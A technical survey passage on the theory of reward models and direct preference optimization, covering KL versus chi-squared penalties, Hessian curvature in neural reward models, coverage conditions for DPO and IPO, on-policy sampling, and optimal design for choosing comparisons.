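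General results agree. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods that use the usual KL penalty without pessimism either need data that cover all policies or have a guarantee that gets exponentially worse as β shrinks. With a pessimistic reward, the data only have to cover the target policy, and the guarantee depends polynomially on 1/β. These error bounds shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but they are for an objective that includes the KL penalty. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example in which maximizing the fitted reward under a KL penalty fails even though the data cover the target policy. The learner in that example observes rewards directly, so the example doesn't settle whether the same failure occurs when the data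 are comparisons.

One solution is to combine the KL penalty with a pessimistic reward estimate. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* does this by replacing the fitted reward with a lower confidence bound. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that in a simpler problem, where each option has its own observed reward, a pessimistic estimate is optimal under both strong and weak KL penalties.

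Another is to change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of π²/π_ref over all responses, minus 1. If the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it misjudges the new policy's average reward by at most

ε √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is this divergence. The KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Suppose the reference writes a certain response once in 1,000 times. With ε = 0.1, the fit can overrate that response by as much as 3.2. Moving all probability to it costs only 6.9β under the KL penalty, or 0.69 at β = 0.1, so the policy does so. The chi-squared penalty at the same β would cost about 100.

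## Neural reward models: what remains of the theory

The guarantees so far assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network. The loss is still convex in the scores, but it need not be convex in the weights, because the scores are now nonlinear functions of the weights.

### The second term of the Hessian

Write ∇m for the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, and ∇²m for its matrix of second derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on one comparison is −(1 − σ(m))∇m. Differentiating again gives

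H = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) ∇m ∇mᵀ − (1 − σ(m)) ∇²m.

The first term has the same form as in the linear case, with ∇m in place of x, and is never negative in any direction. The second term is zero for a linear reward, but in a network ∇²m can have eigenvalues of either sign, so this term can make the curvature negative.

The relative weight of the two terms depends on how well the model fits the pair. At a margin of 4, both terms have a weight of 0.018. At a margin of −4, the first still has a weight of 0.018, but the second has a weight of 0.98. So if the model is confidently wrong about a pair, perhaps because the pair is mislabeled, that pair contributes to the Hessian mostly through the second term.

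These second terms cancel on average if the model is correct. Let m be A's score minus B's, regardless of which wins, and let p be the true probability that A wins. At the true parameters, ∇²m has the factor −(1 − p) when A wins and p when B wins, which average to −p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 0. The Fisher information therefore has the same form as in the linear case, with margin gradients replacing feature differences. If labelers don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, or no setting of the weights reproduces their reward, the terms may not cancel.

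### Two weights and a saddle

The smallest network with this problem has two weights in a row. It multiplies a single feature by a and the result by b, so two responses whose features differ by 1 have a reward difference of ab. If the response with the larger feature wins, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ab)). At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and so is ∇m, which leaves only the second term:

H = −½ [0 1; 1 0].

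The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues −½ along (1, 1) and +½ along (1, −1), so the origin is a saddle. The loss is 0.31 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 0.69 at their midpoint, the origin, so it is not convex.

Gradient descent never moves if it starts exactly at the origin. If it starts at (0.01, 0) with a step size of 0.1, a + b takes almost 100 steps to reach 1. From there the saddle only delays training, but in other networks gradient descent can get stuck permanently. Suppose the first layer outputs max(0, a) instead of a, as a ReLU unit does. Whenever a is negative, both responses score zero, so the loss is 0.69 and the gradient is zero. Each of these points is a local minimum, even though the loss at (1, 1) is 0.31.

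Now suppose the response with the larger feature wins three comparisons out of four. A linear reward would have a single best fit, but the network has a curve of them, because any a and b with ab = log 3 fit equally well. These fits all give the same rewards, so the flat direction along the curve is harmless, unlike a flat direction that changes the scores of new responses. Counting a network's near-zero eigenvalues therefore doesn't measure how poorly the data cover the reward.

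Large eigenvalues are also hard to interpret. The largest eigenvalue of the total Hessian is 1.7 at a = 1, b = 1.10 and 91 at a = 0.1, b = 11.0, but the standard error of the reward difference is 1.15 at both points because the margin gradient grows along with the curvature.

### Frozen features and local approximations

If a developer freezes everything except a linear final layer, ∇²m is zero and all the earlier results apply, including those on separation, coverage and pessimism. The model is then a logistic regression on feature differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* credits Springall with proposing this version of Bradley-Terry in 1973. In the example above, fixing a at any nonzero value makes the loss convex in b.

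The conclusions then hold only for those frozen features. If two responses have identical features, they get the same score no matter how many comparisons are collected. Two pretrained networks can supply different features, so even if each has a unique best fit, the two fits may give different rewards to new responses.

When all the weights change, the linear theory still describes small movements. Near a starting point θ₀,

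m(θ) ≈ m(θ₀) + ∇m(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

so the margin gradients at θ₀ act as fixed feature differences. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), this gives ab ≈ a + b − 1. The approximation is good nearby, but at (2, 2) it predicts a margin of 3 when the true margin is 4. Standard errors from such an approximation assume that the plausible parameter values all lie in the region where it is accurate, and weakly determined directions are where they are most likely to lie outside it.

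### Measured curvature

In 2026, two teams measured curvature in language models trained directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their measurements therefore apply to reward models only by analogy.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, estimated Hessian eigenvalues for direct preference optimization (DPO), SimPO (a variant that needs no reference model) and their own method, GAPO. GAPO downweights pairs whose margins shrink most under a small, deliberately unfavourable change to the model's parameters. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which finds extreme eigenvalues without building the whole matrix, on 1,000 training examples and only the final layer's parameters.

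| Training method | Largest eigenvalue | Average of the five largest | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | 94.9 | −81.4 |

For every method, the most negative eigenvalue is more than half as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. The final layer of a scalar reward model could not produce negative eigenvalues if all the layers below it were frozen, because the score is linear in the final layer's weights. A language model's final layer feeds a softmax over possible next tokens, so the log-probabilities that make up the margin are not linear in that layer's weights.

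Cho and colleagues averaged these eigenvalues over batches, which exaggerates both the largest and the smallest. For example, if one batch has curvatures of 1 and −1 along two axes and another has −1 and 1 along the same axes, their smallest eigenvalues average −1, but the Hessian of their combined loss is zero. The differences between methods are also weak evidence about how well the data determine each model, because networks that compute the same function with different weights can have different eigenvalues.

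On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, GAPO had a win rate of 23.7% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark when it perturbed all the weights, and 20.7% when it perturbed only the final layer. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that fragile margins don't come from the final layer alone.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, measured curvature pair by pair. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, using a method related to DPO that also has a separate loss term for each response. At steps 50, 150 and 250, they computed the curvature of each candidate pair's loss along that pair's own gradient. This takes one Hessian-vector product per pair, which requires little more compute than an extra backpropagation pass.

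Wu and colleagues then looked for spikes, steps at which the gradient's length was more than twice its recent median. Among steps that included pairs in the top quarter by curvature, 21% were spikes, compared with 5% for the pairs that the paper's selection method kept. They conclude that curvature drives the instability.

The comparison doesn't establish that. For a logistic loss, the gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇m‖, where p is now the model's probability for the observed label, and the first term of the curvature is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖². A pair whose margin is very sensitive to the weights will have high values for both the gradient length and this curvature term, whichever causes the spikes. The two groups were also formed differently, one by measured curvature and the other by a selection score.

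That score uses p(1 − p) as its measure of curvature and so leaves out the second term of the Hessian. For a single margin, without a small damping constant, it is

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p = e^(−m),

which simply favours the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Wu and colleagues call these "stable confident errors" because p(1 − p) is small for them. In a network, they are the pairs for which the omitted term has its greatest weight. (The full score adds a term for each response and divides by length, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by margin.) The measurements do not include the signs of the curvatures, which would have shown how often the second term dominates.

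### A convergence guarantee for deep reward models

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so the comparison graph is a set of disconnected pairs. A neural reward model can therefore relate responses from different pairs only through their similarity.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that this can work. Their networks take a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, a vector of d numbers, and pass it through several trained ReLU layers. The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, sets out the assumptions. The true reward must be a smooth function of the embedding, near-certain preferences must be rare, and the network's size must grow with the data at a suitable rate. Then the average error in the predicted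 probabilities, measured by a capped KL divergence, shrinks roughly like

n^(−k/(k + d)),

where k increases with the smoothness of the reward. The network scores each response separately, so the rate depends on d. For a network that read both embeddings together, the same argument would give 2d.

For a reward with smoothness 2, k is at most 4. With ten-dimensional embeddings, halving the bound then takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 dimensions it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as many, so the theorem can't explain why real reward models work unless the reward depends on far fewer dimensions than the embedding has.

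The theorem handles non-convexity by assuming that the training loss is already close to its global minimum, within about the same margin as the error bound. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent gets that close. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a network to reach the exact global minimum is unrealistic.

The curvature weight returns when we convert probabilities to rewards. The bound on the error in a reward difference contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an even match and about 57 for a score difference of 4. The bound also holds only on what the paper calls a large subset of the embedding space. Because the theorem bounds an average over pairs distributed like the training data, the rest of the space can include the unusual responses that a policy finds when it searches for high rewards.

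### Classification instead of comparison

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry loss. Picking the best of several responses only requires ranking them correctly, which any increasing function of the true reward does. They propose labelling each response separately as "won" or "lost", training an ordinary classifier on these labels, and using the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning as the reward. If every response is compared with others drawn from the same pool, better responses win more often, so this reward ranks them correctly.

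The loss for a pair with scores r_w and r_l becomes

log(1 + e^(−r_w)) + log(1 + e^(r_l)).

This is convex in the scores. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it changes when both scores shift by the same amount, and it is lowest when they are centred on zero. That removes the offset for each prompt but doesn't show which prompts get better answers, since every prompt contributes one win and one loss. The argument from ranking doesn't fully cover reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of a reward difference matters as well as its sign.

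The experiments comprise more than 12,000 runs with six base language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with errors added at random. Each new reward model then chose the best of 500 responses, and the existing model scored its choice. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry networks, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. But the Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

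The simulated labeler preferred the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the true reward gap and β sets the labeler's reliability. This is a Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so the Bradley-Terry assumption held, and the classifiers' advantage must come from how the two methods fit a limited amount of noisy data. That advantage may not carry over to human labelers, whose errors follow other patterns.

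### Reward models that disagree on new responses

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far preference data determine a neural reward in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. To make the scores comparable, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. Without it, the rewards for each prompt could have had a different offset in every model.

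The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy was 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Two random picks from the 16 would differ 94% of the time.

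Equal accuracy does not establish that two models agree, because models that are each right on 70% of the held-out pairs could disagree on as many as 60% of them. Different choices among 16 responses may just reflect near-ties. A more telling result is that, as reinforcement learning trained a policy on one of the summary reward models, the rank correlation between the models' scores for the policy's outputs fell. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. The reward models did not change during this training, so the drop must come from the change in the responses.

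For the largest summarization models, choosing the best response with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. These results are for small models from 2023, so we can't infer from them how often current reward models disagree.

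### Coverage, label noise or a wrong model

Models trained with different seeds disagree because the data allow several rewards and the seed influences which one training finds, partly through the features that pretraining supplies. Label noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because all the models for a task learned from the same labels. With fixed features and a well-determined minimum, noisy labels would shift every model by the same amount. Poor coverage also explains why agreement falls as the policy moves away from the compared responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that the distinctions a reward model can learn depend on whether rejected responses come from the current policy, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or human writers.

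Label noise can explain much of the low accuracy on held-out pairs. Suppose the true scores of two responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model pick the better response about 72.5% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 72.5% of their labels. (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports 67.5%, but its own formula for the spread of the score difference gives 72.5%.) A larger T5 model reached 79.5% on summaries, so the summary models had room to improve, but it reached only 71.5% on helpful dialogue.

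In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the effects of coverage and noise are hard to separate. They scored ten responses to each prompt and compared only the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses, while models trained on the best and worst responses worked well. They attribute the difference to label quality, since labels on near-ties are almost random. But near-ties also provide little coverage along the direction of the true reward. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the curvature in that direction, compared with 0.42 for a difference of 2.

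Noisy labels can also affect curvature measurements, because they leave more pairs that the model gets confidently wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, 30.1% of labels were flipped in the most fragile fifth of pairs, which GAPO weighted least by the end of training, compared with 16.9% in the fifth it weighted most. A fragile margin is therefore only weak evidence of a bad label, since about 70% of the most fragile pairs had correct labels.

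Some errors appear in every reward model, which suggests that the model is misspecified. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses contained lists, but after reinforcement learning the share rose to roughly 50%, even with the averaged reward. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. All the reward models extended a weak pattern in the data far beyond the range where anyone had checked it, much like the earlier linear fit that overrated very long answers. Because the models agreed, the reward appeared certain even where it was wrong.

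Poor coverage contributes to these errors, because comparisons with very long summaries could have corrected them. But the problem also arises without comparisons. On a third task, the reward models were trained on individual judgments of whether one text followed from another, and the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contain a factual error. More judgments of the same kind would not have taught these models that a summary should also be informative.

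## Direct preference optimization: the shape of the loss and the coverage it needs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It keeps the logistic loss but computes the margin from the policy's probabilities for the two responses.

### The policy as its own reward model

As before, the policy that maximizes a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β gives each response y to a prompt the probability

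π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the normalizer Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

So we can treat any policy as the best one for some reward and read that reward off its probabilities. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract two rewards. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the margin is m = βh, where

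h = log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)).

DPO minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−βh)).

When β is small, fitting even moderate preferences requires enormous changes in relative probability. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. Then h = log 4 = 1.39. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.14, and the model gives the label a probability of 0.53. To reach a probability of 0.88, h has to be 20, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of nearly 500 million.

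### Convex for log-linear policies, but not for language models

A log-linear policy has the form π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(θᵀφ(y)) / Z(θ). Z(θ) again cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves h = θᵀx and m = βθᵀx. The loss is therefore convex in θ, and each comparison adds

β² σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) x xᵀ

to the Hessian. This is the earlier logistic regression in different units, with βθ in place of the reward parameters. For the comparison with x = (2, 2) and a margin of 0.8, every entry of the Hessian was 0.86. At β = 0.1 it is 0.0086, but the parameters that give this margin are ten times as large, so their relative uncertainty is the same.

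*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this equivalence to reduce the analysis of DPO to estimating a logistic regression. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe the loss as strongly convex when θ has bounded length. Strong convexity also requires feature differences that span the whole space, because the DPO loss is flat in any direction orthogonal to all of them.

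Language models are not log-linear in this sense because they generate one token at a time, and each token's probability has its own normalizer, which depends on the text so far. Once two responses diverge, their normalizers differ and no longer cancel. The loss can then be non-convex even if we train only the final layer.

For example, take two responses of two words each, and suppose θ affects only the probability of the rejected response's second word, which is σ(θ). If the reference policy has θ = 0 and β = 1, then h = −log(2σ(θ)), and the loss is log(1 + 2σ(θ)). The loss equals 0.69 at θ = 0, 1.09 at θ = 4 and 1.10 at θ = 8. The value at θ = 4 is above the average of the other two, so the loss is not convex.

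### Runaway margins and a finite target

If a share η of labelers prefers y_w to y_l, the expected logistic loss is lowest at m = log(η/(1 − η)), so the best h is log(η/(1 − η))/β. As η approaches 1, h grows without limit and the rejected response's probability goes to zero relative to the preferred one's. This happens for every positive β, so the KL penalty in DPO's derivation doesn't prevent it.

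Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. One way to write it is

(βh − 1)².

If a share η of labels favours y_w, the expected squared loss is lowest at h = (2η − 1)/β, which never exceeds 1/β.

| Share preferring y_w | Best h for DPO, β = 0.1 | Best h for IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11 | 5 |
| 90% | 22 | 8 |
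| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 9.98 |
| 100% | no finite value | 10 |

The last row matters even when labelers often disagree. If each pair has only one label, the observed share is always 100%, so a network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can keep lowering the logistic loss by raising all the margins, as with separated data.

The squared loss also has constant curvature. For a log-linear policy, each comparison adds 2β² x xᵀ to the Hessian, whatever its margin. The Hessian of the average loss is therefore 2β² times the coverage matrix Σ_D, with no curvature weights.

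However, IPO's loss fits a less plausible model of preferences. It recovers the true reward if the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/2 plus half the reward difference. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each reward difference is 0.8, so the difference between A and C is 1.6. A would then have to beat C with probability 1.3, which is impossible.

### A bound that contains coverage and curvature

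Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyze DPO, IPO and several related methods together. These methods differ in the loss, in any extra penalty and in the base policy, which replaces π_ref in h. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark π*, which minimizes the expected loss on every pair separately. The policy class must contain π*. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, π* is the best policy under the KL penalty.

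The theorem also assumes that log-probabilities are bounded for every possible response, so h always lies between −M and M. Its other two main assumptions concern coverage and curvature.

For a policy π, Δ(y) denotes log π(y) − log π*(y) minus the average of this difference over the data distribution. The coverage assumption is that, for every policy π in the class, the mean of Δ² under π* is at most C times its mean under the data distribution. This holds, for instance, if no response is more than C times as likely under π* as under the data distribution.

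The curvature assumption is that the expected loss rises at least quadratically away from π*. The excess loss must be at least c/2 times the mean of (h − h*)², where h* is the value of h under π*. For the logistic loss, c shrinks roughly like e^(−βM) as the range of h grows. For the squared loss, c = 2β² everywhere.

If the policy's expected loss is within ε of the minimum, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

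KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^M/2) · Cε/c,

averaged over prompts. Low curvature and poor coverage both weaken the guarantee, and they multiply each other.

The proof first uses curvature to turn the excess loss into an error on the data, where the mean of Δ² is at most ε/c. Coverage turns this into an error of at most Cε/c on responses from π*. The last step relates that error to the KL divergence, which equals

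log E[e^Δ] − E[Δ],

where both averages are over responses from π*. Since log u ≤ u − 1 and e^Δ ≤ 1 + Δ + e^M Δ²/2, the terms linear in Δ cancel, and the divergence is at most e^M/2 times the mean of Δ².

The last term of the printed bound is therefore enough by itself. The published proof bounds the two parts separately, which adds the square roots, and it loses a factor of C from the first one. The paper notes that ε typically shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, so the shorter bound does too, while the square-root terms shrink only like n^(−1/4).

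### The summarization experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the two losses on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They combined each loss with two base policies, the fine-tuned model and a uniform one that drops π_ref from the formula. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each variant. The logistic loss worked best at 0.1, while β made little difference to the squared loss, and they report the squared loss results at 0.5. They trained for 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per step.

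A Gemini 1.0 Ultra model compared the new summaries with those of the starting policy. Both losses improved the summaries at first. With the logistic loss, quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, but with the squared loss it stayed fairly stable. The fine-tuned model was consistently a better base policy than the uniform policy under the squared loss.

| Loss | Base policy | Average h at the end | Reported curvature |
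|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Fine-tuned model | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | Fine-tuned model | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.1, an h of 73 gives a margin of 7.3, so the DPO model assigns the observed choice a probability of 0.9993, which is far higher than the rate at which human labelers agree with one another.

The reported curvatures omit the factor β². With it, they are 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, so the gap between them is about 75,000-fold instead of 3,000-fold. These constants are not a direct measure of quality, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies both c and ε by ten and changes nothing. (IPO's average h is also puzzling, since the largest target at β = 0.5 is only 2.)

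Agarwal and colleagues attribute the better results of the squared loss to its curvature, but the range of h has a larger effect on their bound. The factor e^M is about 110 when h is 4.7 and more than 10³¹ when h is 73, which makes the bound useless for DPO. The experiment therefore agrees with the direction of the theory but doesn't test the formula. It also covers only one small model and one task. The Gemini judge's instructions specified very short summaries, which may have affected the ranking.

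The probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both fell during training, sharply with the logistic loss and mildly with the squared loss. This is possible because h contains only the difference between their log-probabilities, so the loss doesn't change if both probabilities shrink by the same factor. The lost probability moves to responses outside the data.

### Responses that nobody compared

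*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy generates only y₁ and y₂, so the comparisons never include y₃. Suppose DPO learns rewards for y₁ and y₂ that are both only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and y₃ gets the remaining 10% or so.

The reference gives y₃ zero probability, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its penalized reward is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response nonzero probability, which keeps the divergence finite. But y₃ may still be a terrible response, and no comparison penalizes it.

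Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's squared loss doesn't fix poor coverage. If labelers are evenly split between y₁ and y₂, IPO's target is h = 0. Policies that give the three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both meet this target exactly. Song and colleagues prove that under partial coverage, even a policy with the lowest possible expected IPO loss can have a penalized reward of minus infinity. The squared loss has good curvature along every direction in which compared responses differ, but both losses are flat along the direction that moves probability to y₃.

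This doesn't contradict the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, although their coverage assumption involves only π*. They also assume bounded log-probabilities, so π* must give every response positive probability. If the data omit y₃ and the policy class lets the probability of y₃ vary freely, no finite C satisfies the coverage assumption.

Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy in the class produces any response more than C_glo times as often as the reference policy does. Under this condition, the loss in penalized reward is at most of order C_glo times the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses. C_glo can be extremely large for long texts. For example, if each of a text's 50 tokens has probability 0.1 under the reference policy, a policy that always produces that text requires a C_glo of at least 10⁵⁰.

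Online RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the current policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −A and A, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2A/β, because the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. The data then only have to cover policies within that divergence.

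That condition can still be demanding, because with a small β these policies can concentrate on responses that the reference policy almost never generates. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering the best policy alone isn't enough for RLHF with an ordinary KL penalty. For log-linear policies, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* finds a similar gap between DPO, whose guarantee requires coverage of all policies, and pessimistic RLHF, which needs only single-policy coverage.

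Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid method that adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still won less often than PPO, a standard online RL method. The penalty limits drift towards uncompared responses but provides no information about which of them are good.

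### When shared features fill the gap

Shared features can supply information about responses that nobody compared. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only the first two. Let the true parameters be (1, 10), so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints (10, 1), which would make the first response the best and defeat the purpose of the example.)

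The third response differs from the second exactly as the second differs from the first, so comparisons between the first two determine its reward too. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a perfect fit raises the third response's probability to 99% and lowers the probabilities of the other two. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not always a sign of failure.

Their coverage condition for this case is too weak for comparisons because it uses the features themselves instead of feature differences. If the third response had features (1, 1), the condition would still hold. But its difference from the first response would be (0, 1), and the data contain only differences along (1, −1), so its reward relative to the first could be anything.

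In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, DPO raised the probability of the best response although the data never included it. In a second simulation with 500 responses and no shared features, the data covered half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information about which of those responses were good. Plain gradient descent from equal scores wouldn't cause this rise, because it doesn't change the scores of unseen responses and can't lower the normalizer. The optimizer or the starting point probably contributed.

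### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

A developer can also generate new responses with the current policy and collect labels on them. Kim and colleagues compare this on-policy approach with using a fixed dataset, assuming log-linear policies and Bradley-Terry labels. They measure a policy's coverage by the covariance matrix of the features under that policy, which is half the coverage matrix Σ_D if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the policy. C(r) is the largest factor by which the covariance under the target policy can exceed the covariance under a policy within distance r of the target. It is at most e^(2r), so coverage improves as the policy approaches the target.

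For a fixed dataset of n pairs from the starting policy, they prove that the worst-case KL error of any method is at least of order C/n, where C is the coverage factor at the starting distance, unless n is so small that a separate limit applies. Their proof uses a starting policy that nearly always writes the same response. If there are ten possible responses and one is e¹⁰ times as likely as each of the others, only about one pair in 1,200 contains two different responses, and new batches from the same policy are no more informative.

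In on-policy DPO, each round draws n new pairs from the latest policy and refits θ to them, while keeping the original policy as the reference. The proven error after the next round satisfies

r_next² = a · C(r) / n,

where a collects the other constants. Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the policy starts at distance 3 and n = 100a. Successive rounds bring the bound down to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. The same formula with all five batches from the starting policy gives 0.90. With n = 25a, the first round gives 4.0, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument never gets going.

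Reaching a parameter error of δ from a starting distance of r₀ takes on the order of C/δ² pairs with a fixed dataset. On-policy DPO takes about log(r₀/δ) rounds, each using r₀²/δ² or C pairs, whichever is larger, up to further logarithmic factors. With C = 10,000, r₀ = 10 and δ = 0.1, these formulas give a million pairs for the fixed dataset and about 46,000 for on-policy DPO. Both counts grow like 1/δ², but C multiplies this term only for the fixed dataset.

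The comparison describes how sample sizes scale, not how many samples are needed in practice. It assumes β is about 1/r₀, and the upper bound then has a numerical factor of about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features. The labels must also follow the true preferences. If an AI annotator provides them, the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead.

Kim and colleagues warn against replacing the reference with the latest policy in every round. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref e^(Kr/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward.

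Even with on-policy sampling, a bad start increases the amount of data needed, because the first batch must still contain on the order of C pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that drawing half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance removes this dependence on C, and two rounds are then enough.

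## Choosing comparisons that raise the curvature

Generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive, so a developer can save money by choosing carefully which pairs people compare. Each labeled pair adds a term w x xᵀ to the Hessian H of the total loss, where w is the pair's curvature weight, and the developer can estimate this term before anyone labels the pair. Statisticians call this planning optimal experimental design, and it requires a single number that measures how good H is.

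### D-optimal and A-optimal designs

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H, which is the product of its eigenvalues. The confidence ellipsoid around the fit has a volume proportional to 1/√(det H), so this design makes the ellipsoid as small as possible. The determinant is zero if any direction is flat, so maximizing it avoids designs that leave a direction out. The ranking of designs also doesn't depend on units, because measuring length in words instead of characters multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor.

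An A-optimal design minimizes the trace of H⁻¹, which is the sum of the parameters' variances. The trace equals the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of H, so one small eigenvalue can dominate it. A-optimality therefore protects more strongly against leaving one direction very uncertain, but it depends on the units of the features.

For example, eigenvalues of 50 and 2 have the same product as 10 and 10, so the two designs are equally good by the D criterion. The traces of H⁻¹ are 0.52 and 0.20, so the second design is much better by the A criterion. The same happens with the earlier chain and star designs, which have ten options and 360 comparisons. If we fix one score, det H is 10⁹ for both, because the determinant for a connected graph without loops is the product of the edge weights. But the average variance of a score difference is 0.37 for the chain and 0.18 for the star.

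Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality because, unlike A-optimality, it doesn't require inverting H. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prefer D-optimality because it spreads information over all directions, and an error in any direction can put responses in the wrong order. This argument supports A-optimality at least as well, since A-optimality penalizes weak directions more heavily.

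### The gain from one more pair

If H has an inverse, we can write the determinant after adding a pair as

det(H + w x xᵀ) = det(H) · det(I + w H⁻¹x xᵀ).

The matrix w H⁻¹x xᵀ has rank one. It multiplies the vector H⁻¹x by w xᵀH⁻¹x, so this is its only nonzero eigenvalue. Adding the identity matrix raises every eigenvalue by 1, so the last determinant is 1 + w xᵀH⁻¹x. Taking logarithms, the pair raises log det H by

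log(1 + w xᵀH⁻¹x).

The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is the variance of the pair's estimated margin, and the factor w is the variance of its label under the model. A comparison is most useful when the current fit leaves the reward difference uncertain and the outcome is hard to predict.

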